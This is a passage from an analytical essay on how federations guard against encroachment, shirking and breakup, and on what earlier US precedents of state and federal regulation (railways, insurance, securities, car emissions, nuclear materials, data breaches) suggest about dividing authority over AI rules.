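The government has a 25% chance of reaching the 8 that voters ask for if it sticks to its own tasks, since only the top quarter of the range is high enough, and a 30% chance if it encroaches. So it encroaches, although voters should expect much worse results. If voters had asked for only 6, the chances would have been 75% and 40%, and it would have stuck to its own tasks. Elections therefore deter encroachment by a government that expects to win, but encourage it when the government expects to lose. AI policy could be attractive to a government in trouble, because results are hard to predict and few voters know who is responsible for them.

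### Courts as umpire

Courts act only when somebody sues. The usual penalty is mild, since judges void the offending law but don't otherwise punish the government that passed it. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a federal law that made states take ownership of radioactive waste. Courts can also stop a government from shifting burdens onto others, if a legal rule forbids it. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Court struck down Maryland's tax on a bank created by the federal government.

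Shirking is harder for courts to catch than encroachment because judges, like a central auditor, can spot a missing law more easily than weak enforcement. Rulings that protect states from federal encroachment also make it harder for Congress to insist that states do their share. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that county sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers.

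Wechsler and Kramer would leave most disputes between levels of government to politics. *Publius's Theory of Judicial Restraint* attributes a similar view to *The Federalist*: officials at each level will enforce the limits on one another, and the Supreme Court is too small, homogeneous and unaccountable to have the main responsibility for drawing the boundaries. Bednar uses the election model to argue that if voters sometimes reward encroachment, politics can't be the only protection against it.

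*Political Support and Structural Constitutional Law* (2011) questions whether courts and politics are alternatives. Courts are more likely to succeed in enforcing the structure of government when political and social actors support them, so strong political safeguards may show where judicial review will work rather than where it is unnecessary. This is awkward for both camps, because it implies that courts help least when the states have no political allies. Francis, in *Litigation as a Political Safeguard of Federalism*, adds that lawsuits are themselves a form of politics, in which federal and state officials and interested citizens deal with one another. A doctrine that kept these cases out of court would close off that political channel too.

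Another objection is that the Supreme Court is part of the central government, since the president nominates its justices and the Senate confirms them. Bednar (2010) partly answers this in *The Dialogic Theory of Judicial Review*. The Court's power depends on public acceptance, and justices who defy a firm public consensus tend to retreat later. Bednar suggests that federalism may have helped the Court win that acceptance, because in its early years it mostly corrected state legislatures, and people more readily approve of a ruling against another state's law than against their own.

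But public opinion restrains the Court less when the public is divided or not paying attention. Bednar's example is business regulation, where the Court consistently favoured companies and the public took little notice until *Citizens United* (2010), a campaign finance case. Whether a federal statute displaces a state's reporting rule for AI developers is a similarly technical question, so public opinion would probably not constrain the judges much.

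The Court's independence also depends on competition between political parties. *Constitutional Systems Theory* (Bednar, 2013) considers what happens if independent courts require such competition and one party dominates. A court beholden to the national government might then do more harm than no court, because without a court the fights over federal power would at least be openly political.

### Putting flawed safeguards together

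All of these safeguards have serious gaps, but Bednar mainly argues that a combination can still work. *Coverage* (2008), a chapter of *The Robust Federation*, treats complete coverage as necessary, meaning that the safeguards together must be able to reduce each form of misconduct. More protection against encroachment doesn't make up for having none against shirking.

Penalties also have to vary in severity. A government may lose a lawsuit and simply try again, while secession is too drastic a response to almost anything. Together, the mild penalties settle ordinary disputes and the severe ones give governments a reason to accept the result. Bednar argued in 2013 that voters who rarely punish anyone can still make courts and parties more effective, because politicians know that voters could punish them. Mild penalties also let the boundaries move without a crisis. A state can try a new kind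 of AI law, and if it wins in court, the accepted limits of state power shift a little.

Safeguards also make mistakes. In *Redundancy*, Bednar (2008) models each safeguard as having an imperfect impression of what a government has done and a trigger point beyond which it imposes a penalty. The trigger point is often in the wrong place, because courts and parties exist for other purposes too. Safeguards can punish so often that members would rather be independent, so adding more of them is not always the answer to missed offences.

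Suppose that each of three safeguards misses 30% of serious breaches and reacts to 5% of innocent acts, and that their errors are independent. If any one of them can impose a penalty, only 2.7% of breaches escape, but about 14% of innocent acts are punished. If at least two must agree, fewer than 1% of innocent acts are punished, but about 22% of breaches escape. Letting one safeguard act alone therefore suits mild penalties such as court rulings, where a mistake does limited damage and a later court can reverse it, while requiring agreement suits severe ones. Bednar describes the public in roughly this way, as a filter that steps in when milder safeguards have not been enough and often makes retaliation unnecessary.

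This calculation assumes that the safeguards' errors are unrelated, which is why Bednar wants the parts of the system to fail for different reasons. If one party holds the presidency, Congress and most governorships and has chosen most of the judges, all three safeguards may miss the same breaches, and the share of breaches that escape them all rises from 2.7% towards 30%. Gardner's *The Theory and Practice of Contestatory Federalism* credits Madison with the related idea that a federation is always in danger of collapsing into unitary rule or fragmentation, and that only a permanent contest between the levels of government prevents both. The governments need some reason to disagree for that contest to continue.

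By these arguments, the safeguards are weakest against shirking. This weakness matters more for the EU, which has a common AI Act, than for the United States.

| Safeguard | Severity | Encroachment by the centre | Shirking by a unit | Burden-shifting by a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Severe, and can escalate | Large breaches only | Large and visible cases only | Large and visible cases only |
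| Seats and vetoes in the centre | Mild | Good against new laws, weak against executive action | None | Only when units seek it through central law |
| Integrated parties | Mild | Good, unless one party dominates both levels | Some, if the party wants a common standard | Some, through politicians with national ambitions |
| Voters | Severe for politicians | Major breaches that voters agree on | Little, because local voters save money | Little, because the people who pay vote elsewhere |
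| Courts | Mild | Good, if judges are independent and the limit is clear | Failure to pass a law, but rarely weak enforcement | Good, if a legal rule forbids it |

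## Which federations broke up, and which centralized?

Most federations in the historical record have failed. Lemco (1991), in *Political Stability in Federal Governments*, examined 44 federations formed over the previous two centuries and found that 27 had either come apart or turned into unitary states. Lemco still listed the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia among the survivors. Both fell apart within about a year of the book's publication, which makes it 29 of 44, or about two-thirds. (A reviewer in the library magazine *Choice* objected that the Soviet Union was a federation only on paper, in which case it didn't belong in the sample at all.)

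That total combines two opposite outcomes, federations that broke up and federations that centralized into unitary states. We also can't learn much about why federations fail without comparing those that did with similar ones that survived.

### Four failures without a comparison

Thomas Franck's edited book *Why Federations Fail* (1968) does not compare failed federations with successful ones, because all four of its cases failed at least in part. Birmingham's *Book Review. Why Federations Fail* (1968) summarizes the cases, which all grew out of British colonies. Kenya, Uganda, Tanganyika and Zanzibar never formed the federation that many people expected, although Tanganyika and Zanzibar merged into Tanzania. The Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland lasted from 1953 to 1963. Malaysia expelled Singapore in 1965, two years after it joined. The West Indies Federation, which joined Jamaica,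 Trinidad and some smaller Caribbean islands, lasted from 1958 to 1962.

The West Indies Federation's central government was too weak to be worth keeping. In 1961 it said that it should put off taxing incomes and promoting industry, for fear of hurting the islands' economies. Jamaican politicians argued over whether federation would save administrative costs, and whether Jamaica or Trinidad would get the new markets in the smaller islands. Jamaica, which had about half of the federation's people, voted in a referendum that year to leave, and the remaining members did not stay together.

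Franck concluded that a federation needs leaders who are committed to union as an end in itself, and that the prospect of economic gain is not enough. Birmingham calls this requirement "perhaps" a tautology and offers a simpler explanation, which is that a union can enrich its members as a group while leaving some of them worse off. Kenya profited from East Africa's common market at its neighbours' expense, and Tanzania probably lost by it. In central Africa, the federal government raised most of its revenue from Northern Rhodesia's copper and spent most of it in Southern Rhodesia. (That federation had a worse problem, since fewer than 200,000 Europeans controlled it and over six million Africans had almost no vote.)

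Birmingham's explanation is more useful because it is easier to test. Researchers can check whether a member gained or lost, whereas the best evidence that leaders lacked commitment is usually that the federation failed. But four failures are too few to show which explanation is right.

### One region larger than the rest

*Divided We Stand* (Hale 2004) compares federations that failed with those that survived. Hale looked for every ethnofederation since the Second World War. An ethnofederation is a federation that sets aside at least one region for a particular ethnic group. A country counts only while it holds regional elections and is at least partly free.

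Hale asked whether each federation had a "core ethnic region", meaning one with a majority of the country's population or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than the next region's. Hale counts a state as collapsed if, for at least a year, the centre loses control of more than half of the minority regions or a civil war suspends regular government. Malaysia lost only one of its many regions, so it counts as a survivor.

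Hale found 27 cases, which had fared as follows by 2004.

| | Collapsed | Survived, but gave up ethnofederalism | Still an ethnofederation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core ethnic region (14) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| No core ethnic region (13) | 0 | 2 | 11 |

If seven of these 27 states had collapsed at random, the chance that all seven would be in the top row would be about 0.4%. But the cases aren't independent, because the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up as communist rule ended. Counting those three as one event raises the chance to only about 1.5%.

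In Hale's account, a dominant region's government represents so many of the country's people that it can become a rival to the central government, as the Russian Republic's did when it challenged Soviet authority in 1990 and 1991. Smaller regions also stop believing the centre's promises, because the dominant region may be able to force the centre to break them. Serbia had 42% of Yugoslavia's population, and Croatia, the next largest republic, had 20%. Serbian leaders helped set off the secessions that broke up the country when they refused to let Croatia's representative take his turn as chair of the collective presidency.

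A dominant region is also easy to imagine as a country of its own. From 1990 the Czechoslovak federal government carried out economic reforms that cut subsidies to Slovakia and seemed to benefit mainly the Czechs. Slovakia's government rejected the reforms, the Czech leaders refused to compromise, and the country split at the end of 1992, although most Czechs and most Slovaks wanted it to stay together. Filippov and colleagues point out that its economic and ethnic conflicts were arguably milder than those of some federations that survived. Czechoslovakia also had only two republics, so no third republic could mediate.

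Nigeria comes closest to an experiment, because it has been a federation both with and without a dominant region. In its First Republic, the Northern Region had about 55% of the population, and the republic collapsed into a civil war in which hundreds of thousands died. Later republics had many smaller states, and none of them collapsed in Hale's sense, though soldiers overthrew two of them. The comparison isn't clean, because by then Nigerians had also learned how destructive a civil war is.

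The pattern has weakened a little since 2004, when Hale noted that no federation with a core region had come close to lasting twenty years. Belgium and Bosnia have now passed thirty, although Bosnia did so under international supervision. The separation of Serbia and Montenegro in 2006 fits the pattern and is probably an eighth collapse.

A more serious problem is that Hale dates the Soviet ethnofederation from 1990, because earlier elections there were not free. By then the Soviet Union had existed for almost seventy years with the same dominant republic. Hughes (2017), in *Federalism in Eastern Europe*, treats both the long stability of the communist federations and their sudden end as needing explanation. A dominant region may therefore be harmless while one party controls every level of government, and become dangerous when that party loses control.

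Anderson (2014), in *Ethnofederalism*, found that ethnic federations have succeeded more often than not since 1945, and 20 of the 27 in Hale's study did not collapse.

### Six federations that lasted

Federations that stay together tend to centralize, but slowly. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (*Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, 2019) studied Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States from their founding to 2010. They rated 22 policy fields at ten-year intervals on a scale from 1, where only the centre has control, to 7, where only the constituent units do. They rated law-making and administration separately and added five measures of fiscal autonomy, which gave 3,871 observations in total.

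Every federation except Canada became more centralized in law-making, administration and finance. In Australia and Switzerland, every shift in law-making power went toward the centre, and in the United States 89% did. Most shifts were small, and more than three-quarters of those in law-making were by one point on the scale. Change came in bursts in some decades, such as the 1870s in Switzerland and the 1930s in the United States, but many centralizing steps came in quiet times. After some wars, the units got most of their powers back.

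The centre gained the most control over social welfare, environmental protection and agriculture. Environmental protection was among the most decentralized fields when these federations began. The units kept most of their control over schools and law enforcement. Control of defence, currency and foreign affairs hardly changed, since the centre had held it from the start.

In the two oldest federations, the United States and Switzerland, law-making centralized more than administration, and the states and cantons now spend much of their effort carrying out federal laws. In Germany, by contrast, administration centralized slightly more than law-making. Germany had started with an unusually large gap between the two, with the centre writing laws and the Länder (its states) applying them.

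Canada became slightly less centralized over its lifetime, partly because it began with a strong centre and so had less room to centralize. But Dardanelli and colleagues mainly credit a combination of conditions that the other five federations lacked. Canada has few provinces, and most of them are large, with loosely connected economies and powerful governments. Many Canadians identify strongly with their province, and Quebec, the second largest, regards itself as a nation. The biggest single transfer of power to the provinces was in employment relations. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, ruled that most labour disputes were a provincial matter.

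Dardanelli and colleagues conclude that a connected economy and a strong national identity lead federations to centralize, and that constitutional design does little to stop it. Federations centralized whether or not the constitution reserved the powers it didn't assign to the units, whether they had six units or fifty, and whether or not voters had to approve constitutional amendments. Courts did affect centralization, at least in Australia, Canada and the United States, although judges seldom ruled far out of line with public opinion.

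This is a problem for the theory of safeguards, which holds that institutions matter most. The study doesn't refute the theory, because all six federations survived and have courts, elections and regional governments, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without these safeguards. But the study suggests that safeguards strong enough to preserve a federation may still let power shift to the centre for a century or more.

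New technology also affected federations differently. Cars led to more central control of road transport in Australia and the United States but not in Canada. Mass media led to centralization in Switzerland, while the German Länder kept control of broadcasting and the press and coordinated with one another.

### Regions that gained power

Another large data set seems to contradict this. *Regional authority index (RAI) v.3* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2021) estimates the authority of regional governments in 95 countries from 1950 to 2018. *Transparency in Measurement* (2016), a chapter on an earlier version of the index, reports that regional authority rose in 52 countries, about two-thirds of those covered.

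The index adds up ten scores, to a maximum of 30. Five measure self-rule, a region's power over its own residents, such as the power to tax them. The other five measure shared rule, the region's say in governing the whole country, such as a veto over how the national government divides tax revenue (Schakel 2019, *Measuring Federalism and Decentralisation*). Schakel gives averages for the 50 countries with unbroken records since 1950.

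| | Self-rule, 1950 | Self-rule, 2010 | Shared rule, 1950 | Shared rule, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 federal countries | 15.2 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 38 non-federal countries | 4.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Regions gained self-rule mostly outside federations, in countries such as Spain, France and Italy. Within federations, regions mainly gained votes in joint decisions. So the two studies can both be right. A US state can keep its legislature, its taxes and its power to borrow, and so score high on the index, while Congress takes over one policy field after another. Much of the centralization that Dardanelli and colleagues recorded also happened before 1950, when the index begins.

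The field-by-field measure probably suits AI rules better, because a state's overall powers reveal little about who writes the law on chatbots. Dardanelli has also criticized the index directly, arguing that regional power differs in kind between unitary and federal states, so one scale can't capture both.

In the index, regions that have gained authority almost never lose it unless a democracy turns authoritarian, according to Eaton's contribution to Eaton, Faguet and colleagues (2018), *Measuring and theorizing regional governance*. Eaton warns that the index covers formal powers, which some national governments ignore.

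### The United States before and after 1787

Following individual federations over time helps show the two dilemmas, that a weak centre encourages free-riding and a strong one threatens the units. Counts like these don't show either.

Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, the United States had a weak central government. Congress could only ask the states for money, so each state could free-ride, and Congress received less than half of what it requested. New Jersey stopped paying in 1786 to protest New York's taxes on goods shipped to New Jersey through New York's port. A small duty on imports could have solved Congress's money problem, but it needed the consent of all thirteen states. Rhode Island blocked one proposal and New York blocked the next.

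The Constitution of 1787 let Congress tax people directly and regulate trade among the states, and it made federal law supreme. The Articles of Confederation had let any one state veto an amendment, but the drafters bypassed this rule by declaring that the new Constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

By 1832 South Carolina was complaining that the federal government was too strong. Its planters sold cotton abroad and bought imported goods, so the federal tariff raised their costs while protecting manufacturers in the North. In November 1832 a state convention declared the tariff laws void in South Carolina and threatened secession if federal officials used force. President Andrew Jackson answered that no state could annul a federal law. In March 1833 Congress authorized the use of the military to collect the duties and passed a new tariff that lowered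 them in stages until 1842. South Carolina then withdrew its declaration.

No other state joined South Carolina in nullifying the federal tariff. This fits de Figueiredo and Weingast's argument that member states can restrain the central government only if they agree on when it has gone too far. Many Southerners disliked the tariff, but few accepted that one state could cancel a federal law. South Carolina still got the rates lowered, because compromising in Congress was easier than collecting the tariff by force.

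Nearly thirty years later, eleven states did agree that the federal government threatened them, this time over slavery, and the result was the Civil War. Agreement among member states is a safeguard, but it can also destroy the federation, depending on what they agree about.

### Russia's swing from one danger to the other

Russia faced both problems, breakup and centralization, within about fifteen years. Kempton writes in *Russian Federalism* that further disintegration seemed inevitable at independence in 1991. During the 1990s, several regions held back taxes or passed laws that contradicted the federal constitution, and President Boris Yeltsin signed separate treaties with more than forty regions to keep them in the federation. Chechnya fought off the Russian army between 1994 and 1996.

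Apart from Chechnya, Russia held together. Hale attributes this to the lack of a dominant region. Ethnic Russians are a large majority of the population, but they live across dozens of regions, so no single governor could challenge Moscow the way Yeltsin, as leader of the Russian Republic, had challenged the Soviet government.

Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin, then moved power from the regions back to the centre. From 2000 he placed envoys over groups of regions, removed the governors from the upper house of parliament and gained the power to dismiss them. In 2004 he abolished direct elections for governors. Direct elections returned in 2012, but screening rules keep most serious opponents off the ballot. The constitution still describes a federation, an example of the gap between formal and real power that Eaton warns about.

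de Figueiredo and colleagues, who see strong parallels between Russia and the United States under the Articles, argue that when the centre is too strong it can take more from the regions, and the benefits of membership disappear. The regions have stayed nonetheless. That is what one would expect if leaving is very expensive, and after two wars in Chechnya no regional leader could doubt that it was.

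The US Constitution of 1787 strengthened a weak central government without giving it all the power. One plausible reason is that the states kept their own elections, taxes and courts, so state officials did not owe their jobs to the national government. In Russia, governors came to depend on the president for their jobs. But two cases cannot rule out many other explanations, such as Russia having inherited its regions from a one-party state.

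### What carries over to a single policy field

AI rules could splinter far more easily than a federation could break up, and with much less harm. California and Texas can have incompatible AI laws while sharing a currency, an army and a Supreme Court, and nobody has to draw a border or fear for their safety. So the failure of two-thirds of Lemco's federations doesn't predict whether AI rules will splinter. Splintered rules could also be reunited more easily than a country like Yugoslavia, because Congress can replace fifty state AI laws with one in a single session.

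The way these studies chose their cases is another reason for caution. Franck's book covers only federations that failed, while the six in the Publius study all survived. Hale's 27 cases include several attempts by the same countries. None of the studies picked its federations at random, and none is about a technology that changes within months.

The field-by-field evidence on centralization probably applies best to AI. The United States has a highly integrated economy and a strong national identity, the two conditions that went with centralization elsewhere, so Congress can be expected to take over more of the law on AI in the long run. But federations typically centralized by only a small step per decade, and as of 2026 there is no broad federal AI statute to build on. The EU fits these conditions less well. Most of its people identify mainly with their own country, yet it wrote a common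 AI law almost at the beginning and left much of the enforcement to the member states. That division resembles the American and Swiss pattern, in which law-making centralizes further than administration.

Birmingham's point about East Africa also applies to AI rules. A single national rule might save developers a lot of money, and states where they employ many people would share in the savings. A state with no developers and a popular law on chatbots for children might lose the law and get nothing in return. Its representatives have reason to resist even if the country as a whole benefits, unless the federal rule gives their residents something as good.

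### Is California a dominant region?

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California, though Microsoft and Amazon are in Washington state. This makes California look rather like the outsized region in Hale's study. A rule that binds the four California companies reaches most of the country's leading models. As long as Congress has no comparable rule, California's law on advanced models partly serves as national regulation, which resembles the rival authority Hale describes.

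California is far from dominant by Hale's measure, which requires a lead of 20 percentage points in population share. It has between 11% and 12% of the US population and Texas has about 9%, a gap of less than 3 points. California holds 52 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 2 of the 100 in the Senate. Serbia and the Russian Republic could paralyse their central governments, but California can't stop Congress from overriding its AI law if the other states want that.

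US states also have little reason to fear that a dominant region will control the central government's AI policy. Yugoslavia's smaller republics worried that the federal government would end up serving Serbia. But the US president has spent the past year trying to get rid of state AI laws, including California's, so other states have little reason to suspect Washington of working on California's behalf. Some may object that California is in effect legislating for their residents, but that is a complaint about burden-shifting, which a federal ceiling or a court could deal with.

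In Hale's cases, the dominant state's size made the smaller regions want to leave, but in a policy field a dominant state may have the opposite effect. A large state that writes an AI law early gives the others a text to copy, and developers who already comply with that law have a reason to prefer copies to different laws.

Finally, California's influence in AI depends on companies, and a developer that dislikes the state's rules can move its head office to Texas. Moving would help less if the rules cover everyone who offers a model to Californians, because few developers would give up 39 million potential customers.

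## What happened when many US jurisdictions regulated earlier industries?

US states have often regulated an industry before Congress did, with different results. Congress eventually took over railway regulation almost completely, left insurance to the states, and has never passed a general law on data breaches, although every state has one. These cases are closer comparisons for AI regulation than the rise and fall of whole federations, because each concerns a single subject.

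### Railways

States began to regulate railways in the 1870s. Farmers in the West and South depended on railways that had no competition on short routes and gave rebates to large shippers. The farmers' Granger movement won control of several state legislatures, which then limited rates. The Supreme Court upheld such limits in 1877. But state commissions were ineffective and sometimes corrupt, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*.

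A bigger problem was that trains crossed state lines. Illinois forbade railways to charge more for a short trip than for a longer one. The Wabash railway charged ten cents more per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Gilman, Illinois, than from Peoria, although the trip from Peoria was 86 miles longer, according to Oxford University Press' *Wabash Railway v. Illinois*. Illinois won in its own courts, but in 1886 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not control rates on a journey between states, even for the part inside its own borders.

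This left interstate rates unregulated, because Congress had passed no law on them. Its members had proposed over 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to the reference entry *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. Congress passed a compromise within four months of the ruling. It required reasonable rates, banned rebates and set up a federal commission, but left traffic within a single state to that state.

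The commission was weak at first. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates, and Congress strengthened it with laws in 1903, 1906 and 1910, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. Federal power then spread to traffic within states. Texas had kept its internal rates so low that shipping first-class freight 160 miles from Dallas cost 60 cents, the same as shipping it 55 miles into Texas from Shreveport, Louisiana. This was burden-shifting, because it helped Texan merchants at the expense of Louisiana's. In 1914 the Supreme Court let the federal commission override the Texas rates.

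The historian Childs found that state regulators then built a cooperative system with their federal counterparts and later extended the approach to other industries. But authority kept moving to the federal government. In 1958 Congress transferred decisions about ending passenger services from the state commissions to the federal one (Diederich, 2015). In 1995 it gave a new federal board exclusive authority over most rail regulation. The first federal law came about fifteen years after the first state laws, and the rest of the transfer took another century.

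### Insurance

States also regulated insurance first, and in 1869 the Supreme Court made them the only regulators. Virginia had made it harder for insurers from other states to do business there, and the industry argued that this interfered with interstate commerce. The Court ruled that an insurance policy was not commerce, so the federal government could not regulate it.

The Court changed its mind in 1944, in a case about whether federal antitrust law applied to an association of insurers. By then the states had built a system of insurance regulation and taxation on the earlier ruling. Insurers, who had wanted federal protection from state law in 1869, now joined state regulators in defending it against federal control. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, proposed the bill that Congress passed in 1945, nine months after the ruling,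 according to the NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*.

Federal law usually overrides conflicting state law, but under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal statute does not override a state insurance law unless the statute specifically concerns insurance. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* calls this "reverse preemption". The act also exempts insurers from federal antitrust law, but only to the extent that states regulate them. A state that stopped regulating would expose its insurers to federal antitrust enforcement, so both the state and the industry have a reason to keep state regulation.

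The commissioners then wrote model laws, which each state legislature can adopt, change or ignore. They have tended to make their biggest reforms when Congress threatened to step in. After several large insurers failed in the 1980s, Representative John Dingell proposed a federal regulator, and the NAIC responded with an accreditation programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance Regulation*. Outside reviewers examine each state's insurance department every five years, and other states can then rely on that department's checks of a company instead of repeating them. All fifty states were accredited by January 2026, according to the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026).

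Accreditation was better at getting states to pass laws than at checking how well they enforced them. In *Insurance Regulation* (1992), the GAO, Congress's audit office, was not convinced that accredited departments could regulate effectively, because reviewers interpreted the standards permissively and paid too little attention to how departments used their powers. In the late 1990s, the swindler Martin Frankel evaded regulators in several states and diverted more than $200 million from small life insurers.

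Congress made its threat explicit in a 1999 law that would create a national licensing body for insurance agents unless a majority of states adopted uniform or reciprocal licensing within three years. Enough states did so to prevent the body's creation. But some states applied the new laws unevenly, and in 2015 Congress ordered the creation of a similar body.

Many large insurers had also changed sides again by then and were asking for an optional federal charter. They complained that a bank could launch a savings product nationwide in weeks, while an insurer might need two years to get approval from every state. They did not get the charter, and the states are still the main insurance regulators more than 150 years after the first ruling.

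### Securities

In 1911, Kansas passed the first modern law on sales of securities, such as stocks and bonds. Its banking commissioner, Joseph Dolley, believed that swindlers were costing Kansans at least $1 million a year. In the following months, Dolley examined more than 700 applications to sell securities and approved 48. Nearly half the states had similar laws within three years, and by 1933 only Nevada had none, according to the SEC Historical Society's *A Law Whose Time Had Come*.

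After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress also began to regulate securities, but the Securities Act of 1933 explicitly kept state laws in force. Federal officials checked whether a company had disclosed everything that investors needed to know. About 40 states also judged whether the offer was fair and could refuse it, according to a report to Congress by the federal securities regulator, the SEC (1997). In 1980, for example, Massachusetts barred Apple from selling shares in its first public offering to state residents because regulators thought the price was too high. A company had to satisfy every state where it sold shares.

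In 1996 Congress barred states from requiring registration of certain securities, including those on national stock exchanges and shares in mutual funds. Federal disclosure rules already covered them. States could still prosecute fraud and review many smaller offerings. The legal scholar Warren, who opposed the change, objected that it passed with virtually no debate and without widespread public support. It came 85 years after the Kansas law and 63 years after the first federal securities law.

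### Car emissions and the California waiver

California issered the first US limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that other states didn't need to follow because California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own rules, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967, with an exception for California, whose rules had come first.

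California needs federal permission, called a waiver, for each new set of standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specific faults, such as that California does not need separate standards. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones, but only if they copied them exactly. More than a dozen have done so, but carmakers have had to plan for at most two sets of rules.

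This arrangement is now under threat. In 2025 Congress rescinded California's authority to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, after Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for relief. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal an agency's regulation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers to repeal in the same way, including one from 2009. California sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation. On 2 September a federal judge blocked the EPA's move (Shepardson 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, Reuters). The judge objected that the agency had reclassified the waivers as rules while ignoring the consequences.

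Senate Republican leaders asked an appeals court in November to overturn the ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). California's separate challenge to the 2025 repeal was also pending in September. If the repeals stand, a later president could not easily restore California's powers.

Congress took about seven years to settle the division of authority over cars, and the settlement lasted more than half a century. The Senate's 60-vote rule probably helped it last, since opponents of the waiver seldom had the votes to change the law itself. But the waiver always depended on federal consent, which the simple-majority route made much easier to withdraw.

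### Nuclear materials and the 1959 hand-back

Nuclear technology grew out of the secret wartime bomb programme, and at first the federal government controlled it with no role for the states. In 1946 Congress made the government the only legal owner of the materials that can fuel a bomb or a reactor.

Conflict over authority began after 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors and use nuclear materials under federal licences. Hospitals, factories and universities were also using small amounts of radioactive material. States had long been responsible for the health of patients and workers there, and it was unclear how much of that responsibility they still had.

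In 1959 Congress let states take over part of the regulation of radioactive materials. A governor has to certify that the state has an adequate programme for controlling radiation hazards. The federal regulator checks that the programme is adequate and compatible with its own, then signs an agreement and gives up its licensing power over most radioactive materials in that state. It can take the power back if the state fails to protect the public. Reactors stay under federal control. Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962, sixteen years after the federal monopoly began, and about 40 states have now signed one.

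Handing regulation of materials back to the states had an advantage over leaving it to them from the start, because states that lacked the staff or the interest could leave the work to the federal government, and those that took it on had to show they could do it. This arrangement avoids some of the EU's current difficulty with the AI Act, which depends on every member state setting up an authority.

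Minnesota set stricter limits than the federal government on radioactive releases from a nuclear power plant, but federal courts struck down the state limits in the early 1970s. In 1983, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that halted new nuclear plants, because the state's stated reason was economic and federal law covered only safety. A state that cannot regulate a technology's safety may still be able to restrict it under some other power.

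### Data-breach notices

In 2002 California passed a law that requires companies to tell residents when someone has probably stolen their personal data. It took effect in 2003, and no other state had a similar law until 2005. Early that year a data broker called ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold personal records to criminals who posed as legitimate customers. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, as the state's law required. After a public outcry it notified roughly 110,000 people in the rest of the country.

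In 2002, California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. When the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a breach in 2005, it at first notified only Californians. Legislators elsewhere could hardly defend the difference, and many states passed notice laws within a couple of years. Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018, 16 years after California. Congress has considered national bills since 2005 but has passed rules only for particular sectors, such as health care, and has never replaced the state laws.

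The state laws are similar but not identical. Florida gives companies 30 days to notify people and Texas gives them 60, so a company can comply with both by using the shorter deadline everywhere. At least one difference is a direct contradiction: Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach in the notice to residents, while California requires a description of what happened. Companies solve this by writing a separate letter for Massachusetts. This adds legal work but costs little, because each letter goes to one person in one state.

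### Which conditions led Congress to preempt?

| Industry | Goods or networks cross borders | Dominant regulator | Did industry want federal rules? | What moved authority | Did Congress displace state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes | None | Divided | Court ruling | Yes, in stages |
| Insurance | No | None | No, until about 2000 | Court ruling | Mostly no; it protected state law |
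| Securities | No | None | Yes, by 1996 | Industry pressure | For national offerings |
| Car emissions | Yes | California | Yes, once other states considered rules | Other states' plans | Yes, except for California |
| Nuclear materials | Yes | Federal government | No private industry in 1946 | War, then private use | Yes, but it returned part |
| Data breaches | Only data | California | Divided | ChoicePoint scandal | Only in some sectors |

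Congress displaced state law in all three industries whose products or networks physically crossed borders, but it also displaced state law on shares, which aren't physical goods. The difficulty of making a separate version for each state fits the six cases better than physical movement does. A railway can't run one interstate train under several rate systems, and it is expensive to design and certify a car for each state. A share offering has one price for everybody, so if one state demands a lower price, the company must lower it everywhere or leave that state out. A breach letter is easy to vary by state, and Congress has left general breach laws alone.

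Having one dominant regulator made less difference, since California led on both car emissions and data breaches, with opposite results. New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own emissions rules, which threatened carmakers with several standards at once. On data breaches, the other states mostly followed California's approach.

The wishes of the regulated companies were a better predictor. Congress acted on cars soon after manufacturers came to support federal rules, and it protected state insurance law when insurers asked it to. But insurers who later wanted a federal charter didn't get one, and some railway owners fought the federal commission in court for years. Industry support seems to make a federal takeover more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one.

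After crises, Congress mostly added federal rules without removing state ones. The Securities Act of 1933 kept state securities laws. After the 2008 financial crisis, when the government rescued the insurer AIG, Congress increased federal oversight of large insurers but left the states as the main regulators. The ChoicePoint scandal led to dozens of new state laws. But Congress displaced state securities registration in 1996, when there was no major crisis. So a disaster involving AI might well produce a federal AI law, but it could leave state laws in place.

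Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and several of the conditions occurred together. The choice of cases could also easily make preemption seem more common than it is. Fu and Phillips-Robins examined air travel, food labels, cars, medicines and nuclear power, and identified three motives for preemption: preventing conflicting state laws, stopping one state from imposing its rules on everyone, and using federal expertise. These motives fit their examples well, but Congress acted in all of their main examples, and they leave out the histories of insurance and data breaches.

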